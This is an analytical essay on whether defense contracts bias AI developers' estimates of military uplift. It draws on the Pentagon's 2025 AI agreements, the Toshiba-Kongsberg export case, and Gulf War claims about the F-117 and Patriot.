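# Does Defense Revenue Lead AI Developers to Understate or Overstate Military Uplift?

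## Why AI companies both sell to militaries and judge what their models add to military power

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models sell them to armed forces. These companies also test their models for dangerous abilities and report results to governments and the public. Both activities involve military uplift, which is how much an AI model adds to what a military or an armed group could do without it. A defense ministry pays for uplift, and a regulator may want to limit who gets it. A developer that deals with both is estimating the same uplift that its defense revenue depends on. Defense revenue is money, received or hoped for, from armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors. Observers disagree about whether it leads developers to understate uplift, overstate it or neither.

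Leading AI developers were evaluating their own models before they began selling to militaries. Developers have their models before anyone else does, and governments have largely built their rules around what developers find. According to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations, and companies have set themselves thresholds, levels of assessed capability at which a safeguard or an official restriction applies. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and Google dropped a comparable ban in 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. By the summer of 2025 both companies had Pentagon contracts.

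### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is a difference between two situations, so nobody can read it off a model alone. Paskov and colleagues describe uplift studies as measuring how far access to a model shifts people's performance on a task, relative to what they would have managed otherwise. The usual design, set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, gives one group the model and leaves a control group with other resources. (The Forum is an industry body of AI developers.)

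A hypothetical planning staff needs 40 hours to prepare an operation without a certain model and 25 hours with it, an apparent uplift of 15 hours. If officers then spend five hours correcting the model's mistakes, the job takes 30 hours and the uplift is 10 hours. If an older program that this staff doesn't have would have cut the job to 33 hours, the new model saves three hours compared with a staff using that program.

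The true figure for these staff is 10. A company that advertises 15 makes an overstatement, a judgment or claim that puts military uplift above its true level. A company that reports three makes an understatement, which puts uplift below its true level. Each company can reach its figure without inventing it, the first by leaving out the checking and the second by picking a convenient baseline.

Real trials also leave room to overstate or understate uplift. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, human staff produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported from a general's briefing. Per plan, that is 320 seconds against 0.8, a factor of 400. But some of the AI plans would not have worked, and a commander who has to find out which ones loses part of the time saved. The next experiment, DASH-3, also measured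 quality. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account by Henley, reports that human planners typically took about 19 minutes and 48% of their options were viable, while AI tools worked up to 90% faster and the best of them reached 97% viability. This compares the best AI tools with typical humans, in a simulation where people had to enter the weather by hand. The gain may well be large, but the comparison favors the tools, and six of the seven teams supplying them came from industry.

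Choosing the "without" side of the comparison is also getting harder. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and the interviewees complained that baselines shift as AI spreads into everyday work and that models change mid-study. They also note that "uplift" is something of a misnomer, since some studies find no improvement.

### One ability in different hands

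Uplift is the value of the product to a military that buys a model, but safety researchers mostly use the word for a hazard. The Frontier Model Forum introduces it as help with "a particular type of attack or harmful behavior". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses it as the increase in expected harm over a baseline without AI. Using estimates from language models, the paper calculates that current AI raises expected harm most for phishing and lowers it in two other scenarios, one of espionage and one of ransomware.

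Some developers tie safeguards to uplift in this second sense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company whose threshold is "material uplift", beyond what public research and tools offer, that would enable a non-expert to produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It criticizes the company for never defining "material". Without a numerical threshold, the company decides whether its own test result counts as material uplift, even though it wants to release the model.

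The ability that makes a model useful to a buyer often makes it dangerous when an adversary uses it. If the model saves a friendly planning staff 10 hours, it would save an enemy staff the same time, and if both sides have it, neither gains a lead. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both the people defending a network and the people breaking into it. The same finding can therefore both help and hurt sales. Saving 10 hours is a reason for the Pentagon to buy the model, but an official who worries about rival armies could see it as a reason for export controls, which would close other markets to the seller.

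The trade outlet C4ISRNet carried a report in July 2026 that Chinese researchers had used leading OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI systems for defense. Concern about use by adversaries can lead a company to give up revenue even without a legal order. In a public statement on its dealings with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

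Military value and hazard overlap only in part. A model that helps soldiers' families get medical care is useful to the Pentagon and poses little hazard, while helping an amateur make nerve gas is purely a hazard. A model that lets a staff plan air strikes in three-quarters of the usual time would fall far short of the weapons threshold quoted above, so under a rule like that a developer can find substantial military uplift and not have to add any safeguards.

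### The Pentagon's 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. The office also credited the companies with pioneering work on the "potential benefits and risks" of the technology, so it chose them partly for their expertise in judging its risks.

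OpenAI's agreement had begun a month before the joint announcement. OpenAI (2025) presented it as help with the department's "administrative operations", such as health care for service members and purchasing data, and with cyber defense. The Pentagon's own notice, reproduced in HigherGov's database of federal contracts as *HQ08832590012*, refers to "warfighting and enterprise domains".

All four deals are prototype "other transaction agreements", which let officials negotiate terms for each deal instead of using the standard federal ones, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The $200 million is a ceiling. At the time of award, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI and the same amount to Anthropic, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*.

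Much of what is publicly known about the terms comes from more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to give the Pentagon training sessions, feedback on its AI strategy, joint tabletop exercises (simulations of real-world situations) and access to their best models. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Anthropic said in its announcement of the award that it would also fine-tune prototypes (train them further) on the Pentagon's data.

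The agreements also allowed the companies to receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on operational missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. This access matters a good deal for the question of bias because measuring military uplift properly requires realistic tasks and some idea of how staffs perform now. These clauses could give sellers both, while an academic or a regulator would have trouble getting either. A company that sees the plans early also learns what its customer will want next.

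Two provisions then have the companies judge AI models for the military, which is also their customer. Under the first, they brief the military on "frontier AI model performance" and likely future uses, and under the second, they carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers that coming models might bring. The contracts justify this by citing the companies' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and the Pentagon's wish "to avoid strategic surprise". Anthropic described its part as anticipating and mitigating adversarial uses of AI.

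Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. In Khlaaf's view, the companies' forecasts have offered little evidence and have favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. The contracts show that the conflict exists, but not whether it slants the forecasts made under them, because those forecasts are not public.

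A buyer with four competing suppliers could in principle compare their accounts or run its own tests. The Pentagon was probably not well placed to do the testing. DefenseScoop asked whether and how the office had vetted the four companies' models before the awards and did not get a full answer. A later commentary in War on the Rocks argued that the department lacks the capacity to independently verify what AI vendors deliver.

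The redactions in OpenAI's Pentagon contract fall close to what an outsider would most want to check. As the project grew, the Pentagon added deliverables, and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In the amendment of 27 February 2026, which extended the deal to classified networks, the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the text of the section on testing and refining OpenAI's "Mission Models" was also redacted. That section is legible in another version of the contract, which defines these models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this version was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this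 version was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation.

Refusals affect measurements of military uplift. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when asked to rank targets for drone strikes, so a test of that version would find little uplift for targeting. Researchers could learn almost nothing from that result about a version built to comply.

The prototypes have since led to wider use. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed procurement deals with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had by then merged with xAI. The deals left out Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use (SiliconANGLE, *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic*, 2026). At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's internal AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*,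 2026). Two weeks later the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

### Where a bias could enter, and in which direction

"Bias" can mean three different things here, as the planning staff example shows. The first is a biased belief. Engineers who hope for a follow-on contract may persuade themselves that the five hours of checking will vanish with practice, and so sincerely think the model saves 15 hours. The second is a biased statement, as when they know the figure is 10 but tell the buyer 15 or a regulator three. The third is a biased choice of what to test. The company may publish accurate results from tests on biology and computer intrusion but never time a planning staff, so it has nothing to report about military planning. That choice is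 biased if the prospect of sales guided it. Every published sentence can be true, but if the untested uplift is real, leaving it out counts as understatement.

Choices within a test can have the same effect. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, and a tester who skimps on it, say by giving the model no military data, will get a low score that is correct for that set-up. Companies also choose what to release. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons, and published studies often leave out details of method. Security can be a good reason to withhold a weapons-related result, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company withheld the result for that reason or because doing so suited the company.

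There are four competing views on how defense revenue affects developers' estimates of military uplift. The first is that it leads developers to understate uplift, because a high estimate invites restrictions on a product they want to keep selling. The second is that it leads them to overstate uplift, because impressive claims win contracts, justify secrecy and support regulations that established firms can meet more easily than their rivals. The third is that the direction depends on how close the model is to a threshold and on the audience, with higher estimates for military buyers and lower ones for officials who could restrict the product. The fourth is that defense revenue is too small a share of these companies' income to affect their judgments much.

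## The view that defense revenue makes developers understate military uplift

A finding of large uplift can attract military customers, but it can also lead to restrictions. Those who expect understatement think developers usually care more about avoiding the restrictions than attracting the customers.

### What a high finding can cost

A high estimate of military uplift can reduce a developer's sales. It may lead officials to impose export controls, which would close foreign markets or make the company apply for a license for each customer. It may also delay a model's release, and the revenue from it, while staff add safeguards. Employees may object to military work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of its staff protested. A government may also class the product as a weapon. The United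 States treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996, and software companies sold weaker versions abroad to comply.

A low estimate of uplift avoids this trouble. Officials are also less likely to check it, since they have no obvious reason to open an inquiry into a model that reportedly adds little to military power. This gives a company with an army waiting for delivery another reason to prefer a low estimate.

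### Understating without lying

Suppose an army's engineers can find 10 of 100 faults in a drone's guidance software on their own and 60 with a model's help. The uplift for this army is 50 faults. A developer that would rather not report that figure can avoid doing so without stating anything false.

The easiest way for a developer to understate military uplift is not to test for it. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework does not request tests of whether a model can help develop lethal autonomous weapons (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*).

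A developer can also run the test with weak elicitation. If the engineers get only a chat window, and the model cannot read or run the code, they might find only 25 faults, which would lower the measured uplift to 15. Good elicitation takes staff time and computing power. According to Coggins and colleagues, OpenAI's framework leaves that spending to the chief executive or a person the chief executive names, so the executive who answers for sales can also decide how thorough the tests will be.

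A third way is to choose a generous baseline. The developer might report an uplift of 20 by comparing the 60 faults with the 40 that top specialists find using every public tool, even though the army in the example doesn't have those specialists. If the developer also uses the weak test, it compares 25 with 40, and the model seems to be no help.

"The internet already offers this" is an argument of the same kind, and sometimes it is right. Restricting a model for giving out what anyone can look up achieves little, so OpenAI's framework prioritizes risks that are "net new". Cold War export law also allowed for this argument. In *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Wrubel (1989) describes a "foreign availability" exception, which let American exporters ask for a license on the grounds that the buyer could get the same goods elsewhere.

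In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company used this route to try to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused because the presses would help the Soviet aircraft industry, then agreed because France could supply them. The case then went to Cocom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls. Cocom rejected the sale because France had never admitted selling such machines, although investigators found that it had. The company's baseline argument was apparently correct, but it still lost the sale. Regulators checking such an argument may find that a rival seller holds the evidence and has good reason to hide it.

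The last method is to understate uplift through wording. A developer can report all 50 faults but classify them as "software maintenance". An official who would stop a tool for improving attack drones might not look closely at one described as maintenance.

### The Toshiba Machine case

In the early 1980s a supplier lied to a licensing authority about a product with military uses, and courts, journalists and historians have documented the case well. Toshiba Machine was a Japanese toolmaker about half owned by the electronics group Toshiba. It had begun selling to communist countries in 1975 to replace orders lost after the oil crisis, according to the Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988). A Soviet trading organization then asked for four milling machines, each two stories high, that could shape ship propellers up to 11 meters across.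 Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. In *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian defense study, Wicken (1988) puts Toshiba Machine's contract at $17 million and Kongsberg's at about $2 million.

The machines could control nine axes at once, but Cocom's rules allowed sales to the Soviet Union only if a machine controlled no more than two. An axis is a direction in which a machine can move or turn its cutting tool or the piece it is cutting, and controlling more of them together lets it cut more complicated curves. This mattered for submarine propellers because navies hunt submarines by sound, and a precisely shaped propeller is quieter. Wrubel reports that the Soviet Union sought such tools after the spy John Walker revealed how well the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller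 noise.

On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry to export a different machine, a two-axis model called the TDP 70/110, to an electric power utility in Leningrad. No such model appeared in the company's sales brochures. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, the two companies altered the machines to a lower specification before shipping them, to match the paperwork, and Kongsberg's employees converted them back in Leningrad.

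Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that it was selling the permitted version of its controller. According to Wicken, neither country's customs service was equipped to inspect the goods, so in practice the authorities checked papers the companies had written. The Tokyo court found that Toshiba Machine had taken advantage of officials who assumed that "truth is written in all the application forms" and who trusted a large trading company. In 1984 Toshiba Machine shipped four smaller, five-axis milling machines worth $10.7 million, this time calling them drilling machines, and the ministry again let them through.

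Accounts differ on how the sales were discovered. In the Japanese account, an employee of the small trading firm that had arranged the deal wrote to Cocom in December 1985, after allegedly demanding money to keep quiet. Pentagon officials told reporters that they had worked it out from a series of clues. When the Japanese ministry began asking questions in 1986, Toshiba Machine's staff destroyed documents and gave false answers, and the ministry closed its inquiry. It opened a second inquiry after American pressure and a newspaper story in March 1987.

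Police then seized company papers and employees' diaries, and the presidents of Toshiba Machine and its parent company both resigned. In March 1988 the court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen and gave two of its managers suspended prison terms. It convicted them only of supplying parts and software for the machines, because the time limit for prosecuting the original sale had passed.

How much the machines helped Soviet submarines is much less certain. According to a Pentagon source in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, a secret American assessment estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that catching up would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. The naval analyst Norman Polmar told the same newspaper that the machines were highly unlikely to have quieted the newest submarines. Those submarines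 were in the water by mid-1984, and the machines were not fully tested until that fall. Polmar did expect the machines to cause problems in the long run by making good propellers faster and cheaper to produce.

Wicken comes to a similar view. Soviet designers seem to have already known what a quiet propeller should look like, and Norwegian and American experts believed Soviet workers could finish one by hand. The machines let them make many more, which mattered to a navy with around 300 submarines.

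Toshiba also made a baseline argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that the company's own investigators said employees had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union. An American official replied that the submarines had become silent only after the Japanese machines arrived, but that claim fits poorly with Polmar's dates.

The court record shows that nine axes were falsely described as two, but nobody has established how much military uplift the description hid. The judges saw no proof that the sale had harmed international peace and security. Some of those who publicized the damage also had an interest in a high figure. Wicken argues that a Pentagon office played up the military consequences because it needed public support for export controls that Congress and industry wanted to loosen.

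The two sales brought in about $28 million. But even if the Pentagon's lower figure was a hundred times too high, they cost the United States $250 million, and Toshiba Machine had no incentive to count that cost when it filled in the form.

The Japanese ministry had an easier job than an AI regulator in one respect, because an engineer sent to the factory could have found out how many axes the machines were built to control. A model has no comparable feature to count, so a regulator who wants to know how much it would help an army has to run its own test or trust the developer's.

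### Lower standards for military AI

A developer can also accept a worrying test result and argue that the risk is worth taking. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the drive to adopt AI for national security has lowered the safety standards for AI.

They begin with nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of risk analysis, thought engineers should estimate a technology's dangers and democratic institutions should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers still work to numbers of this kind. One common scale for safety systems allows up to one failure in every 10 times the system is needed at the lowest grade, and no more than one in 10,000 at the highest.

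No government has settled on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and AI safety organizations have set their own instead, and have justified looser standards by citing an arms race with China. They call this "safety revisionism", meaning that developers keep the terms of safety engineering but change what they mean.

Khlaaf and West's main example is the "safety case", which in defense work is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have applied the term to much vaguer claims, such as the claim that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without saying how low that risk must be. The developers also rely on tests of general ability, which Khlaaf and West compare to certifying vehicles in general instead of one design of aircraft. An officer who reads "safety case" may then assume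 that the model has been examined as a missile system would be.

This account of how military demand could make a product's dangers look smaller is plausible, but it doesn't clearly support the claim that developers understate uplift. Khlaaf and West are mostly concerned with failures, such as a system that picks the wrong target or that an enemy can tamper with. They also think that developers exaggerate what AI can do in war. A developer that plays down a targeting model's many mistakes is overstating how much the model helps, because the army will have to catch those mistakes or suffer the consequences.

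The paper also doesn't compare any company's standards before and after it took military money. It blames the arms-race argument, which also appeals to organizations that have nothing to sell to an army.

In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office, and that testing normally takes much longer than the Pentagon took to make its four AI awards in 2025. With fewer testers, the Pentagon would be less likely to catch a company that understated or overstated a model's abilities.

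### How much of the motive comes from defense revenue

The obvious objection to this view is that understating what a model adds makes it harder to sell. A general who reads that a model adds little will wonder why the army should pay for it. The objection is weaker against baseline arguments, because a seller can say that a particular army doesn't need the product without suggesting that the product is poor.

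In July 2025, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, played down the risk that chip exports would strengthen China's military. Washington was restricting the exports because of that risk, and Huang was defending them. He told CNN that "we don't have to worry about" Chinese military use, because China's forces "simply can't rely on" American technology that Washington could cut off at any time. He added that there was "plenty of computing capacity in China already", as quoted in Newsio's *Nvidia CEO downplays U.S. fears* (2025). (Meta made a similar argument in 2024, after reports that Chinese military researchers had used its Llama model.) Huang's arguments would not put off customers, because they imply nothing bad about the chips.

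Huang's claims may have been sincere, and the one about existing capacity has some merit. His claim that China's military would avoid American chips has held up less well. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by a US congressional commission, which said that the Chinese military was trying to get Nvidia's best chips and that export controls were keeping it behind. *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reports that Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Pentagon, thinks the chips could help China threaten American military superiority. The commission's finding doesn't establish the size of the uplift, because an army can want a chip without gaining much from it, but it does make the claim that China's military doesn't need the chips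 hard to accept without evidence.

Nvidia mostly had civilian sales at stake, not defense revenue. China accounted for 13% of its sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO downplays China risks ahead of Beijing trip* (2025), and Huang was insisting that the Chinese military would not be among the users. A chipmaker that had never sold to a military would have had the same reason to make that claim.

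The same holds for AI developers with many civilian customers. Suppose a company earns $900 million a year from civilian and foreign buyers and $100 million from its own country's military. If a finding of high uplift led to export controls that cost it a tenth of the $900 million, its military sales would have to rise by 90% to make up the loss, so it has a strong motive to keep the finding low. If the two figures were swapped, the controls would cost $10 million, and a rise of little more than 1% in military sales would make up the loss. The second company earns nine times as much from defense and has far less reason to understate uplift. Export controls don't stop a developer from selling to its own armed forces, so revenue from those sales gives it some protection against the controls.

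Kongsberg's history also suggests that a supplier risks more by deceiving a government it depends on for income. Wicken traces the company's illegal exports to a computer division that was close to bankruptcy and needed any order it could get. Many European engineers also saw Cocom's rules as a way of protecting American industry, which must have made them easier to break. Kongsberg's arms business, however, gave it a reason to be careful. It had a contract to supply Penguin missiles to the US military, and Wrubel notes that if it lost that contract, it could have lost other military customers too. After the scandal, the United States banned government purchases from Kongsberg and Toshiba for three years, according to an order in the National Archives' *Executive Orders*.

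Defense revenue itself could still push estimates down in some situations. A developer that sells to foreign armies could lose that income to export controls. One whose engineers object to weapons work may call a military project administrative or defensive to keep both the contract and the engineers. If a government classed a model as a weapon, the lawyers and testers who had to approve it could delay a military order for months. In each case, the company would lose this motive to understate uplift if it stopped selling to armed forces, whereas Nvidia, or a developer that mainly wants to keep selling its civilian product abroad, would still have its motive.

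## The view that defense revenue makes developers overstate military uplift

A developer that plays down military uplift makes its model harder to sell, and people who expect overstatement think developers usually worry more about this than about restrictions. Arms manufacturers and weapons laboratories also had reasons to exaggerate, and in several cases auditors later compared their claims with the records.

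### Claims that win contracts

Armed forces buy new equipment to gain an advantage over an enemy, so a company selling an expensive product has to promise a large advantage. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, an unguided bomb cost the United States $649 on average, while a laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000, or about 47 times as much. Texas Instruments advertised its most advanced guidance system as "one target, one bomb". If that was true, a guided bomb saved money on any target that would otherwise have taken more than 47 unguided bombs, leaving aside the cost of aircraft and crews.

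In a sample of 20 targets, GAO found that aircraft had dropped an average of four of these guided bombs on each, and never fewer than two. At that rate, the guided bombs save money only if the same target would have taken more than 188 unguided ones. GAO accepted that small targets took clearly fewer guided bombs than unguided ones, so the weapon was an improvement, but a smaller one than the slogan implied.

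Competition can push the winning claim above the truth even if every bidder is honest. Suppose four developers offer planning models that would each save a staff 10 hours, and their imperfect tests give savings of 7, 9, 11 and 13 hours. The estimates are right on average, but a buyer who picks the highest is promised three hours more than the model would save. A bidder who knows the buyer chooses this way also has a reason to inflate its estimate.

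A supplier that hopes for repeat orders has reason not to inflate its claims, because the buyer should notice once the product is in use. After the Gulf War, however, the buyer made many of the same claims as the suppliers.

### The F-117 in the Gulf War

GAO collected manufacturers' claims from annual reports, filings with the financial regulator, brochures and advertisements, and compared them with wartime records. The most prominent claim was about Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft. After the war, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Lockheed all reported that 80% of its bombs had hit their targets.

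About a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. GAO therefore estimated that 55% to 80% of the bombs dropped hit their targets. It also found that a scheduled F-117 mission had only a 75% chance of releasing its bomb, partly because of bad weather. Together, these figures give a planned strike a 41% to 60% chance of hitting.

At the top of that range, GAO and Lockheed agree on the results of the bombs dropped and differ only over whether to count missions on which the aircraft dropped none. A planner deciding how many aircraft to send needs the lower figure, which includes those missions. GAO still called the F-117 highly effective.

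Lockheed also chose a flattering baseline. It wrote that F-117s made up less than 2.5% of the coalition's tactical aircraft but attacked 31% of the first day's targets, which makes each one look about as useful as a dozen ordinary planes. But Lockheed's total included aircraft that couldn't drop bombs. F-117s made up 32% of the American aircraft that could deliver laser-guided bombs against hardened targets, and commanders assigned them 35% of the first day's strategic targets, roughly in proportion to their numbers.

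The best-known argument for stealth, that Iraq never damaged an F-117, has the same problem. Iraq damaged or destroyed only 1.7 aircraft for every 1,000 strikes, and F-117s flew relatively few missions, all at night and at medium altitude. GAO calculated that any type of aircraft flying so few missions would most likely have avoided damage.

Lockheed said the F-117s "collapsed" Iraq's air defenses on the first night. The F-117 unit's records list hits on nine of its 15 assigned air-defense targets that night. Intelligence analysts assessed 11 of the 15 and judged that eight needed another attack. Another 167 aircraft struck air-defense targets the same night, so Lockheed was claiming credit for a result that many others helped produce.

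Some manufacturers told GAO that they had little information about how their products had performed and had relied on hearsay. They may have been repeating what the Pentagon, their customer, told them. GAO found that Pentagon officials' statements about the same weapons were about as inaccurate as the manufacturers'. The Pentagon had purchases to defend, and its 1993 review of what to buy cited the wartime success of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs. These claims show that people who gain from a weapon's reputation tend to inflate it, but they don't show that sales revenue distorts judgment more than a military budget does.

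The Air Force's supporters thought that GAO had understated what the new weapons could do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* objected that an earlier summary of the study made stealth aircraft and guided bombs look no better than older, cheaper weapons. Intelligence analysts had assessed the damage to only 357 of 862 strategic targets, so the records were not complete enough to settle the question. GAO had good evidence against particular claims, but much less on how far the new weapons outperformed the old ones.

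### Patriot interceptions

During the same war, the US Army used Raytheon's Patriot missiles to defend Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scuds. On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush visited the company's Massachusetts plant and said that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992).

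The Army's figures then came down. In December 1991 it claimed a success rate of more than 80% in Saudi Arabia and more than 50% in Israel, as Hildreth (1992) of the Congressional Research Service told Congress. By April 1992 the Army had lowered these figures to 70% and 40%, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*

That September, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that only about 9% of Patriot engagements had strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as radar data placing the Patriot close to its target. The true success rate may have been higher than 9%, but GAO concluded that nobody had the data to establish it.

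Much of the error came from the way the Army counted. A Patriot explodes when its computer calculates that the target is near. According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the computer could record a "probable kill" even when the missile had exploded too far away to do any damage. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched went after debris or false targets.

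The Army also took a lack of damage on the ground as a sign of success. Testifying for GAO in *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis (1992) pointed out that some units never looked for damage. One engineer surveyed the sites in Saudi Arabia in 24 days, always days or weeks after the impact, when the craters had often been filled. In several cases, Patriot crews reported destroying more warheads than there were Scuds.

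The percentages were the Army's, but Raytheon helped with the assessment behind them. The committee reports that the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 to help analyze how the company's own missile had performed. Between three and nine Raytheon employees worked on the analysis. A company spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that Patriot was "very, very important" to Raytheon's finances. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers are similar in that the companies brief the Pentagon on how well their own models perform.

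The committee concluded that representatives of the administration and Raytheon had misled the public, though it thought many of them probably didn't know their statements were false. It blamed the first wrong reports mainly on the confusion of war, misleading computer signals and the lack of systematic ground searches. An organization with no stake in Patriot might have made the same mistakes at first. The stake probably mattered more later, when the Army and Raytheon had time to check and still defended figures their evidence didn't support.

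As the numbers fell, a Raytheon manager, Robert Stein, proposed judging Patriot by the course of the war. The coalition had held together, Israel had stayed out and few civilians had died. If Patriot caused these outcomes, its uplift was large even if it missed most warheads. But other things also affected them, and nobody can rerun the war without Patriot to see how much it contributed.

Patriot's best-known critic, Theodore Postol of MIT, also relied on weak evidence. He had studied television footage and concluded that Patriots hadn't destroyed any warheads. Experts whom GAO (1992) consulted in a separate review said such footage couldn't reliably show hits and misses.

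### Secrecy and the X-ray laser

An AI developer that claims its model provides great military uplift can argue that publishing the evidence would help an enemy, which may well be true. The public then hears the conclusion without seeing the test, so outsiders cannot find mistakes in it. A high estimate of uplift also gives the company a respectable justification for withholding things it would like to hide for commercial reasons, such as its training methods and poor results.

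GAO's 1997 review shows how secrecy can protect a claim. The public version quotes a McDonnell Douglas brochure on the "incredible accuracy" of its Tomahawk cruise missile but omits the missile's hit rate, which remained classified. The Pentagon had told Congress that 98% of Tomahawks had launched successfully. That figure matches the 282 of 288 missiles that got safely into flight, but it doesn't measure how many hit their targets. GAO could disclose that about as many Tomahawks had failed to reach their targets as had hit them.

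The dispute over the X-ray laser at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California involved much more secrecy. The laser was a design for a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to power beams capable of destroying missiles, and it was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. The claims came from Livermore scientists, not from a company or an armed service. The University of California ran the laboratory for the US Energy Department, so Livermore had no shareholders, but its weapons research depended on government funding.

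According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), the physicist Edward Teller wrote to the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, in December 1983 that test results for the X-ray laser were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later, Teller told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that a newer design the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Livermore had not yet tested that design in a nuclear explosion.

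Roy Woodruff, who oversaw the work on the laser, drafted letters to correct both claims. In the draft to Nitze, he described a weapon like the one in Teller's letter as "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, said he would rather Woodruff didn't send the letters, so Woodruff held them back and briefed both officials in person. Woodruff resigned as head of defense systems in October 1985. The following February, Batzel told a congressional committee that no data yet supported the claim about the Soviet missile force.

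Livermore had used promising reports on the X-ray laser to win research funding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). Before a meeting between Teller and Reagan planned for June 1985, Keyworth sent the White House chief of staff a memo, *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President* (1985). He warned of "rather startling claims" by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood and predicted that Teller would want $50 million to $80 million for underground tests the next year.

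Keyworth was unsure the weapon would ever work, but he still wrote that the Energy Department should find the money, as a hedge against a Soviet breakthrough. An exaggerated claim can therefore win funding even from a skeptical official, because a small chance that the claim is true can justify the spending if a rival might get the weapon first.

Woodruff was a less detached critic than this account suggests. GAO found that most of the claims he objected to were similar to claims in Livermore's official reports, including some of his own. About two weeks after drafting the first correction, he wrote to Keyworth and other officials that two of the three results in question were "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", which is stronger than Teller's wording. The unsent letter to Nitze also said that the older, less ambitious design could reach its target brightness if funding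 rose to about $150 million a year. Batzel told GAO that the letter was inappropriate because it discussed budgets.

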